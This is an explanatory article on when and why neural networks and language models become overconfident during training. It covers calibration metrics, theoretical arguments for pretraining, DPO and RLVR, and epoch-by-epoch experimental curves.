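# When models become overconfident during training, and whether it can be caught early

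## What overconfidence is and how it is measured at a checkpoint

A neural network that classifies images or answers questions gives a probability with each answer, called the model's confidence. People and downstream software use it to decide which answers to act on and which to check. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, for example when only 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are right. This comparison is meaningful only on held-out data, which the developers kept out of training, because a model can be both certain and right about anything it has memorized.

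*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, an older five-layer network, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet classified more pictures correctly, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Both models were fully trained, and finding out when such a gap appears requires testing a model during training. Developers of current language models mostly don't publish how well confidence matches accuracy, even for finished models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no such figures.

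### Checkpoints and the stages of training

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Anyone with a checkpoint can load it and test it on a fixed set of held-out questions. Repeating the test on a series of checkpoints shows how accuracy and confidence change during training.

An image classifier usually has one stage of training. The network goes through the same labelled pictures many times (each pass is an epoch), and each step is meant to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class.

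Language models go through several stages, and each starts from the checkpoint that the last one left behind. Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the order that most studies of the subject assume. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe it, pretraining comes first and is by far the longest: the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining continues on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, and another 50 or 100 billion get the model used to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no training as an assistant. Post-training then has three steps:

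- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on chosen example answers;
- preference training, on pairs of answers of which one is marked better, here by direct preference optimization (DPO);
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model samples its own answers and earns a reward when an automatic check finds them correct.

Not every team follows this order. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. For the largest, the team first trained five separate experts with reinforcement learning, then merged their weights into one model, and did supervised fine-tuning last. "After fine-tuning" can mean quite different things in two model families. A merged model also isn't a checkpoint from any single training run.

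Both teams released their intermediate checkpoints, and without them outsiders could not study the question. But the checkpoints are far apart. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has 70 checkpoints for a run with about 22 trillion tokens of pretraining, so neighbouring pretraining checkpoints are more than 300 billion tokens apart on average. A gradual change that takes fewer tokens than that will look like a sudden jump.

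### Four ways to read confidence

The simplest reading is the option probability. For each possible answer (the classes of an image, the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test) the network computes a raw score, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence is the largest probability the model assigns to any of the answer options. With two options, it depends only on the margin, which is the difference between their logits, and a margin of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95. Confidence carries information about correctness. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on pairs of visual options of controlled difficulty and found that among equally hard images, answers with a larger margin were more often right.

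Free-text answers have no fixed list of options, so the second reading uses the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. Multiplying them gives the sequence probability, which shrinks as answers get longer. Many studies therefore take the geometric mean over the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$\bar p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

A model's confidence in a multi-token answer depends on whether it is computed as the product of the token probabilities or as their geometric mean. Five tokens at 0.95 each have a product of 0.77 and a geometric mean of 0.95. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the product and *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean, so a "confidence of 0.95" is a far stricter condition in the first paper than in the second.

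A third way is to sample the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Answers with different wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", should count as the same, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, have another language model reduce each sample to a short answer. They take the share of samples in the largest group of matching answers as the confidence. The last way is to ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage after its answer.

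These readings can give very different results for the same model, and even a single type of reading can change with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models and four question sets, kept every answer fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read off its token probabilities. Mean confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models were underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Chat formatting has a similar but smaller effect. Huang and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to the assistant version of Mistral-7B and, with the same weights, counted 1,630 wrong answers at confidence 0.95 or above using the official chat template and 864 using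 a plain prompt.

Step-by-step reasoning also distorts token probabilities. The reasoning often determines the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer tokens are highly predictable whether or not the answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) traced this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one case, the model arrived at a length of 3 inches when the correct length was 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rose as it reasoned. Agreement among ten samples remained a reliable signal in the paper's tests.

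Agreement between samples is a much worse sign of correctness on short factual questions than on reasoning problems. Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors of assistant models ten times each, and 68.4% of them came back as the same false name. On a small scale, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that three further samples all agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. This is probably because separate attempts at a reasoning problem can go wrong in different ways, while a false association in the weights produces the same error each time.

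Studies disagree most about the confidence that models state as a number. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence was the best of their signals at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they used 100 questions and each model made fewer than ten errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small assistant models 524 trivia questions, and on average the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) also found that stated confidences took at most 12 distinct values per dataset. A more basic problem for tracking a model through training is that stated confidence may not be available until post-training has begun, since the base model Cacioli tried gave no number when prompted to continue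 a text.

For these reasons, the safest way to track confidence from pretraining to the end of training is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the options in multiple-choice questions, with the same prompt at every checkpoint. The drawback is that most people don't use these models to answer multiple-choice questions. With any confidence measure, changing the prompt between checkpoints can look just like a change in the model.

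### Calibration and its error scores

A model is calibrated when confidence and accuracy agree at every level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

Out of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. This is a property of the whole set, so it can't be used to identify which 20 are wrong.

With a finite test set, nobody can check the condition at every $p$, so the standard score sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, often 10 or 15. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_m$. This is the expected calibration error:

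$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The expected calibration error of Guo and colleagues' two image classifiers was 4.9% for the LeNet and 16.5% for the ResNet. The value changes somewhat with the number of bins, a weakness that Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) point out in their survey, *Calibration of Neural Networks*.

Because of the absolute value, ECE counts underconfidence and overconfidence alike. Ma and colleagues therefore also report the positive calibration error, which keeps only the bins where confidence is the higher of the two:

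$$\mathrm{PCE} = \sum_{m:\,\mathrm{conf}_m > \mathrm{acc}_m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\bigr)$$

Both scores are averages, and the errors that do the most damage are the ones that no confidence filter would stop. The high-confidence error rate counts these directly, for a threshold $\tau$ such as 0.95:

$$\mathrm{HCE}_\tau = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with confidence} \ge \tau}{N}$$

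Even a calibrated model gets some high-confidence answers wrong. In the main comparison by Huang and colleagues, the base version of Mistral-7B gave 2,475 answers with confidence of 0.95 or above, and 97 of them were wrong. That is 3.9%, about what one should expect at that level of confidence. The error rate points to overconfidence only when it exceeds the rate implied by the model's confidence.

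Calibration is separate from ranking, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer confidence 0.7 and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, yet its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. The usual score for ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Adding the same amount to every confidence doesn't change AUROC, so a model can become badly overconfident during training while its AUROC stays the same.

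Temperature scaling is a common fix for poor calibration. After training, one divides all logits by a single number $T$, fitted on held-out data, before applying the softmax. This never changes which answer has the highest probability, and it reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

### Two checkpoints and a misleading score

In an invented training run, a model answers the same 1,000 questions at two checkpoints. At the early checkpoint, it gets 40% right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.60. At the later one, it gets 85% right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.97.

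| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 85% |
| Confidence on every answer | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 150 |
| Wrong answers at confidence 0.95 or above | 0 | 150 |

With a single confidence value there is a single bin, and ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap fell from 0.20 at the early checkpoint (0.60 confidence, 0.40 accuracy) to 0.12 at the later one (0.97 confidence, 0.85 accuracy), so calibration improved by that score. The positive calibration error shows the same improvement, because it equals ECE when the model is overconfident at both checkpoints. But a user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.95 would have accepted none of the 600 early errors and would now accept all 150 later ones. If 97% of the later answers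 were correct, as the confidence implies, there would be 30 errors.

ECE fell because accuracy rose faster than confidence did. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* how this happens in general. If every answer has confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$ is lower, ECE is $q - a$, so each extra correct answer lowers ECE even if confidence doesn't change. Across 40 comparisons between real models, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67. Their strictest remedy is to compare two models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong, which typically kept about 78% of the questions. They apply it to different models, but it works equally well for two checkpoints of one run. In the invented run, confidence on every question that both checkpoints get wrong rose from 0.60 to 0.97, so the apparent improvement disappears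 under this comparison.

Whether this model became overconfident between the two tests depends on what is measured. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy was already there at the first test and had shrunk by the second, but the model now gives a new set of wrong answers with near certainty. Asking when a model becomes overconfident therefore involves three separate questions. The first is when the gap between confidence and accuracy opens on held-out questions. The second is when particular wrong answers become stable, recurring with high confidence at checkpoint after checkpoint, which requires a record of each question rather than an average. The third is whether anything measurable changes before either of these happens, early enough for someone watching the run to act on it.

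## Theory: why further training raises confidence

Cross-entropy loss can always fall further, because it reaches zero only when the correct class has a probability of 1, which softmax gives only if the correct logit leads by an infinite margin. So a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by multiplying all its logits by a number above 1. This changes none of its predictions, but the network becomes more confident in each one. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (Liu, Rony and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason why classifiers become overconfident during training. The extra confidence is justified on the training data, where every answer is right, but on held-out data the network makes the same mistakes as before with more confidence.

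### A two-class example

Suppose a model chooses between two classes, and the logit of the class it chooses is always ahead of the other by the same margin $s$. Its confidence on every example is then $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ for a right answer and exactly $s$ more for a wrong one. With accuracy $a$, the average loss and its slope are

$$L(s) = \ln(1+e^{-s}) + (1-a)\,s, \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = \sigma(s) - a$$

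The slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is confidence minus accuracy. Gradient descent moves parameters in small steps against the slope, so it raises $s$ when confidence is below accuracy and lowers $s$ when confidence is above it. But $a$ is the accuracy on the data used for the step. If the model gets all of its training examples right, the slope is negative at every finite $s$, and $s$ keeps growing regardless of how the model performs on held-out data.

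Let held-out accuracy be 90%. Held-out loss is lowest where $\sigma(s) = 0.9$, which gives $s = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$.

| Margin $s$ | Confidence | Training loss | Held-out loss | Confidence minus held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | −0.169 |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| ln 19 ≈ 2.94 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 0.346 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.093 |

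Accuracy is the same in every row. The model is underconfident at first, perfectly calibrated at $s = \ln 9$, and overconfident after that. Between the second row and the last, training loss falls from 0.105 to 0.007, while held-out loss rises by more than half. At $s = \ln 19$, all the held-out errors reach the 0.95 threshold together and become high-confidence errors. In a real network, margins differ between examples, so errors would cross the threshold one by one.

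*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows how quickly $s$ grows for linear classifiers on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. No finite set of weights minimizes the loss on such data. After $t$ steps, the weights have grown roughly like $\ln t$ and the loss has fallen like $1/t$. For the training examples nearest the boundary, the margin is $\ln t$ plus a remainder that stays bounded on almost every dataset.

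If that remainder is constant, the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the model's confidence, which equal $e^s$, grow in proportion to the number of steps. Going from confidence 0.90 (odds of 9) to 0.95 (odds of 19) then takes slightly more steps than the model has already taken, and going from 0.90 to 0.993 takes about 15 times the number already taken. Confidence would cross a threshold such as 0.95 fairly soon after it passes accuracy, then keep rising slowly for a very long time.

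The theorem covers plain gradient descent without regularization, meaning without a penalty on large weights, and extends to deep networks only in a restricted case. It also explains why developers don't simply stop early. As the weights grow, their direction slowly turns toward the boundary with the widest margin, so accuracy can improve even as validation loss rises and calibration worsens.

### Overconfidence without memorization

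The two-class example relies on a model that has learned its training set perfectly, but Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that overconfidence can appear without this. They studied logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the function $\sigma$. Their data was also generated by a logistic model, so the fitted model has the right form. It has far more examples ($n$) than parameters ($d$), so it can't memorize them.

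They let $n$ and $d$ grow together with $d/n$ approaching a small constant $\kappa$. At every confidence level $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the gap between confidence and the true frequency then converges to a positive number:

$$p - P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \hat f(X) = p\bigr) \;\to\; C_p\,\kappa + o(\kappa), \qquad C_p > 0$$

The cause is estimation error. With finite data the fitted weight vector $\hat w$ points at some angle $\theta$ to the true vector $w_*$. On inputs where the fitted logit is $z$, the true logit has the average value

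$$\frac{\lVert w_*\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta \cdot z$$

so any tilt, and any excess length of the fitted vector, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The true logit also varies around this average, which pulls the true frequency further toward one half. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 parameters, the fitted model was overconfident at all confidence levels.

The result has limits. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, as in classical statistics, the small remaining error is about equally likely to be overconfidence or underconfidence. A penalty on large weights generally reduces the gap, and Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for $\sigma$ that makes the fitted model underconfident at some confidence levels. The theorem describes only the finished fit, so it can't be used to tell when during training the gap opens. It does imply that doubling the number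 of examples for the same number of parameters should roughly halve the gap.

### Why one pass over fresh data is different

There is a good theoretical reason to expect that pretraining with cross-entropy loss won't leave large language models badly calibrated. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that the expected loss on an event with true probability $v$ is lowest when the prediction is $v$. An ideal model with unlimited capacity and data would therefore be calibrated. Real models fall well short of that ideal, and Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the guarantee still holds for them in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*

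Their answer depends on how much adjusting the finished model's output could lower its loss. An adjustment is a function that maps each predicted probability to another, for example 0.99 to 0.90. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such function lowers its expected loss. This is because replacing 0.99 with 0.90 lowers the loss if events predicted at 0.99 happen 90% of the time, while any replacement raises the loss if predictions already match frequencies.

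For limited adjustments, which change the logits smoothly and by at most 4, they proved a version with numbers. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in cross-entropy that such an adjustment can achieve, and $S$ a smoothed measure of calibration error. Then

$$2S^2 \le G \le 4S$$

If no adjustment could reduce the loss by more than 0.005, $S$ is at most 0.05. In the two-class example at $s = 5$, with errors spread evenly over the two classes, shrinking the logits back to $\ln 9$ would cut held-out loss from 0.507 to 0.325. So $G$ is 0.182, and $S$ is 0.093, equal to the confidence gap. This adjustment is the temperature scaling of Guo and colleagues, with a temperature of about 2.3.

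A deep network can make a simple adjustment of this kind itself by changing its last layers, so if the adjustment would reduce the loss, training would probably have made it already. Błasiok and colleagues call this step informal and speculative, and it fails for less flexible models. Logistic regression, for example, can't change the shape of its output curve. On two overlapping uniform distributions it ends up badly miscalibrated, although always predicting 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated.

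The guarantee also concerns the loss on new data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training data. The two losses can diverge when the model sees the same examples repeatedly. If the model is at $s = 5$ with 90% held-out accuracy, its accuracy on a fresh batch is also 90%, so the slope $\sigma(s) - a$ is $0.993 - 0.90 = +0.093$, and the next step lowers $s$. On a batch it has already memorized, its accuracy is 100%, so the slope is $0.993 - 1 = -0.007$, and the next step raises $s$. Overconfidence therefore raises the training loss throughout a single pass over fresh data, but stops doing so on repeated data once the model has learned the answers.

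Błasiok and colleagues use this contrast to explain why older image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets completely, were poorly calibrated, while models trained on massive datasets are often well calibrated. But data is fresh only if each individual passage is new to the model. If a document appears a hundred times in a pretraining corpus, the model makes many passes over it, even if the developers go through the corpus only once.

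### Calibrated models still make factual errors

A model can be well calibrated after pretraining and still make many errors, and for some facts good calibration requires errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. In their setting, a model generates documents without a prompt, each document makes at most one claim about such a fact, and every such claim in the training data is true.

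Some of the text that people go on to write will contain facts missing from the training data. A classical estimate by Good and Turing gives their share: it is about equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. A calibrated model has to give roughly that much probability to statements it has never seen. Among plausible unseen statements the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, and the model has no way to tell them apart, so nearly all of this probability lands on falsehoods. With probability of at least 99% over training sets of $n$ documents, and if no unseen statement is much likelier than the others,

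$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of published articles tend to appear many times, and arithmetic follows rules, so the bound does not imply errors on either. The framework's definition of "hallucination" is also broad. In an example from *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

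Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to questions and to models that may answer "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with $N$ training examples and at least $E$ wrong answers available per question, their bound is

$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

For birthdays, $E$ is 364. With 100 million training examples and 20% of birthdays seen once, the two middle terms add up to about 0.02, so a model with $\delta = 0$ must err at least 18% of the time. With one million examples, the lower bound drops to about 8% because it is looser on smaller datasets.

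The miscalibration $\delta$ is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it rates above a threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to those same responses. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to rescaling those responses' probabilities, just as $\sigma(s) - a$ was the slope in the two-class example. Pretraining should therefore make $\delta$ small. However, a small $\delta$ is a weak requirement, since even a model that spreads its probability evenly over all strings satisfies it.

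None of this makes a base model overconfident. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can give each date a probability of 1/365. Its guesses will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which matches its confidence. The theorems show that a model can't be both calibrated and perfectly accurate on such facts, but they allow every error to have low confidence.

Kalai and colleagues attribute confident errors to later training and to how developers grade models. When a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, "I don't know" is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mainly grade this way. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. At $t = 0.9$, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. The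 grading argument explains why models guess when they could abstain, but not why the probability of the guess should rise, which depends on the training objective.

### What margin bounds can and cannot settle

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tried to connect calibration to a quantity one can follow throughout training. They use the true margin $m$, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit of any other class, so it is negative whenever the model is wrong. Their robust version takes the smallest margin that any slight change to the input can produce. With $K$ classes and any data distribution, they proved

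$$\mathrm{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr]$$

where $m$ is the robust margin. Once every training example has a positive ordinary margin, a two-sided bound holds on the training set, with $Q$ now computed from ordinary margins:

$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \mathrm{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q$$

In the two-class example at $s = 5$, training $Q$ is $e^{-5} = 0.0067$ and training ECE is also 0.0067, so the bound is tight to two significant figures. Accuracy on this training set is 100%, so the error is all underconfidence. Growing margins remove this underconfidence and also open the gap on held-out data.

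The bound is too loose to be of much use on held-out data. Even ignoring input changes, which would only loosen it further, the held-out value at $s = 5$ is $0.9e^{-5} + 0.1e^{5} \approx 14.8$, while ECE can't exceed 1. At $s = \ln 9$, where the model is perfectly calibrated, $Q$ still equals 1. A few errors with large negative margins dominate the average, and the theorem doesn't account for whether the model's confidence in them fits its overall accuracy.

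Morosini and colleagues recognize this gap between training and test data. They also warn that the margin between the top two logits may rise on test data while ECE gets worse, because the margin grows on confident errors too. Another theorem bounds the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends as the weights change) by the same $Q$, if the weights have a limited effect on the logits. Curvature could therefore be a useful sign of calibration on the training set, but the theorem doesn't establish this for held-out questions.

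### Preference training

For each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO measures how far the model has moved toward the preferred one, relative to a frozen reference copy:

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. Huang and colleagues show that its slope is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta r)$, which is negative at every finite $\Delta r$. Gradient descent on a single pair therefore never stops pushing the two answers apart, though it pushes less and less. At $\beta\,\Delta r = 5$ the slope is about 75 times smaller than at the start. The gradient on the logits of a classifier that already gets everything right shrinks in the same way.

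Their theorem also states that confidence in wrong answers must approach 1, but this depends on an assumption that doesn't follow from the slope. $\Delta r$ compares two particular answers, while confidence depends on the model's most likely answer, which may be neither of them. If both answers start with a probability of 1% and training cuts the rejected one to 0.01%, $\Delta r$ is 4.6, but only 0.99 percentage points of probability have moved, so no answer's confidence can have risen by more than that. Huang and colleagues connect the two quantities by assuming that the model lowers its loss by scaling up its final logits. This assumption is plausible when the model has no information that would separate the two answers.

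Treating each pair alone also ignores disagreement in the data. If the preference goes one way in 90% of similar pairs and the other way in 10%, and the model can't tell the pairs apart, the loss has a minimum at $\beta\,\Delta r = \ln 9$. The margin $\beta\,\Delta r$ can grow without bound only if the model can fit pairs individually, which becomes more likely with repeated passes over a small preference set.

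Huang and colleagues propose flattening the slope by capping $\beta\,\Delta r$ at 3.8 or less, with a lower cap when the reference model is more uncertain. Above the cap the slope is exactly zero, so a pair that training has already separated that far no longer adds to the margin.

### Rewards for correct answers

In RLVR, a reasoning path earns a reward of 1 if it ends in a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Expected reward is therefore the total probability of all correct paths, so a model that splits its probability evenly between two correct paths earns the maximum. Ma and colleagues argue that this reward makes overconfidence unavoidable. Their first proposition, that without a term that rewards variety every optimum puts all probability on a single correct path, is too strong. The proof in their appendix shows that any mixture of correct paths is optimal, with single-path solutions as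 the extreme cases.

The difference matters when measuring confidence. Two correct paths with probability 0.5 each give a low sequence probability but perfect agreement on the final answer. At any of these optima, the model is always right on the training question, so full confidence in the answer is justified there. Ma and colleagues' explanation of overconfidence again depends on the gap between training and held-out data. They add that a model with extreme margins on training questions will also have them on similar new questions, where the answer may be different.

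A simpler argument needs no memorization. Suppose that on some type of question the model can only narrow the answer down to two candidates, of which the first is right 60% of the time. If it gives the first with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

Average accuracy rises until $q = 1$, while cross-entropy on the same questions is lowest at $q = 0.6$. A model that moves from $q = 0.6$ to $q = 1$ improves its average accuracy from 52% to 60%. But its confidence in the first answer rises from 0.6 to 1, and that answer is still right only 60% of the time. A reward for correctness isn't a proper loss, and fresh questions don't correct the problem as they do in pretraining.

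In their second proposition, Ma and colleagues consider correcting overconfidence by adding a calibration objective to the reward. They argue that, in an overconfident model, the direction that improves accuracy conflicts with the direction that improves calibration. They measure the alignment between the two directions as a negative number times the covariance of $R$, whether a path is correct, and $\varphi$, the confidence attached to it. The alignment is therefore negative whenever correct paths have higher average confidence than wrong ones.

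The proof assumes that the confidence attached to each path stays fixed while the probabilities of the paths change, which isn't true of confidence read from token probabilities. It also assumes that the accuracy confidence should match stays fixed, so it leaves out the effect of training raising that accuracy.

The conflict between accuracy and calibration can disappear when the calibration loss accounts for how training changes accuracy. Suppose the loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, and half of a model's paths are correct, with confidence 0.9 on the correct paths and 0.7 on the wrong ones. Average confidence is 0.80 and the gap is 0.30. If training raises the share of correct paths to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.82 and the gap shrinks to 0.22. As long as path confidences are between 0 and 1, shifting probability to correct paths never raises average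 confidence by more than it raises accuracy. The conflict that Ma and colleagues describe is real for methods that treat a measured accuracy as a constant target, but accuracy and calibration don't have to trade off in general.

### When the gap should open

These arguments predict different timings, so measurements at successive checkpoints can tell them apart.

| Training | When overconfidence should appear | How it should develop |
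|---|---|---|
| Many passes over the same labelled examples | After training accuracy has pulled ahead of held-out accuracy | Fast at first, then with the logarithm of the number of steps |
| Too few examples per parameter, without memorization | No particular date; present in the finished fit | Smaller in proportion as examples are added |
| One pass over fresh text | No lasting gap; frequent errors on rare facts, at low confidence | Any temporary gap should close again |
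| Preference training | Mostly on later passes over the same pairs | Slower and slower, and it stops at a cap if there is one |
| Rewards for correct answers | From the first steps, on questions the model can't settle | Fastest at middling confidence, slow near certainty |

Held-out loss is a poor guide to when overconfidence begins. In the two-class example, its minimum coincided with perfect calibration only because accuracy stayed constant. If accuracy instead rises from 90% to 93% while $s$ grows from 2.20 to 3.5, held-out loss falls from 0.325 to 0.275, even though confidence is now 0.97, which is 0.04 above accuracy. A developer who waits for held-out loss to rise would therefore miss the start of overconfidence.

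Training accuracy should give an earlier sign of overconfidence. Under cross-entropy, the slope $\sigma(s) - a$ pulls confidence toward accuracy on the training data, so in the two-class model lasting overconfidence can't develop until training accuracy exceeds held-out accuracy. In reinforcement learning, overconfidence can develop before then. On questions whose answers the model can't determine, its confidence can exceed its accuracy even on the training data, and the gap should show up in the answers it samples during training.

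## Controlled training runs: calibration followed epoch by epoch

In theory, a classifier trained repeatedly on the same examples should become overconfident once its training accuracy exceeds its held-out accuracy. Researchers can check this by training a network from a known starting point and testing it after every epoch. Most of these experiments use small image classifiers, which train in hours rather than months.

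### The first curves

Guo and colleagues noticed in 2017 that the held-out loss of their networks began to worsen while accuracy was still improving, and they linked this to poor calibration. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues studied this link in detail by training a ResNet-50 for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They cut the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) tenfold after epochs 150 and 250.

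After the first cut, test loss rose markedly, and test ECE rose with it. The rise in loss came entirely from images the network got wrong, since its loss on the others kept falling. Throughout training, the network's probabilities became more concentrated on a single class, whether its answer was right or wrong.

Mukhoti and colleagues also sorted the training images into 25 confidence bins at several points in the run. By epoch 300 the network classified every training image correctly, but over the next 50 epochs images still moved from lower bins into the top one.

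By the end of training, the network had a confidence of 0.99 or above on 95.9% of the 10,000 test images, and 96.7% of those answers were right. About 315 were wrong, whereas a calibrated network would get at most 96 wrong at that confidence. The network made about 495 errors in total, so nearly two-thirds of them would pass a filter set at 0.99.

A run with a different kind of network shows the crossing from underconfidence to overconfidence more clearly. In *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a four-layer graph network to sort scientific papers by topic from their words and citation links. The network saw labels for only about 5% of the dataset's 2,708 papers. Accuracy and held-out loss settled around epoch 150, when the network was still underconfident, and hardly moved through epoch 400. Confidence overtook accuracy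 between epochs 200 and 300, where ECE was lowest, and by epoch 400 ECE had climbed to 7.8%.

This resembles the two-class example, where held-out loss also hardly moves while the gap is small. Anyone tracking only loss and accuracy would have missed the change.

Slightly stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, was enough to keep ECE near its lowest value. Liu and colleagues trained five types of graph network with the settings from each network's original paper, and all five ended up underconfident on all three datasets. So the same architecture can become overconfident or underconfident, depending on how and for how long it is trained.

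In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found the same rise in confidence when they fine-tuned language models for classification. The models' confidence kept growing as training went on, whether or not their answers were correct.

### When the gap opens

The most recent curves come from *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Validation ECE was lowest around epoch 60, then rose while accuracy improved only a little. The paper found similar curves for a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and for the language model Llama3-8B fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On SciQ, another set of science questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 93.0% early in fine-tuning to 93.4% later, while its ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%.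 ECE rose less for Qwen3-8B-Base, from 2.4% to 3.1%, while accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7%.

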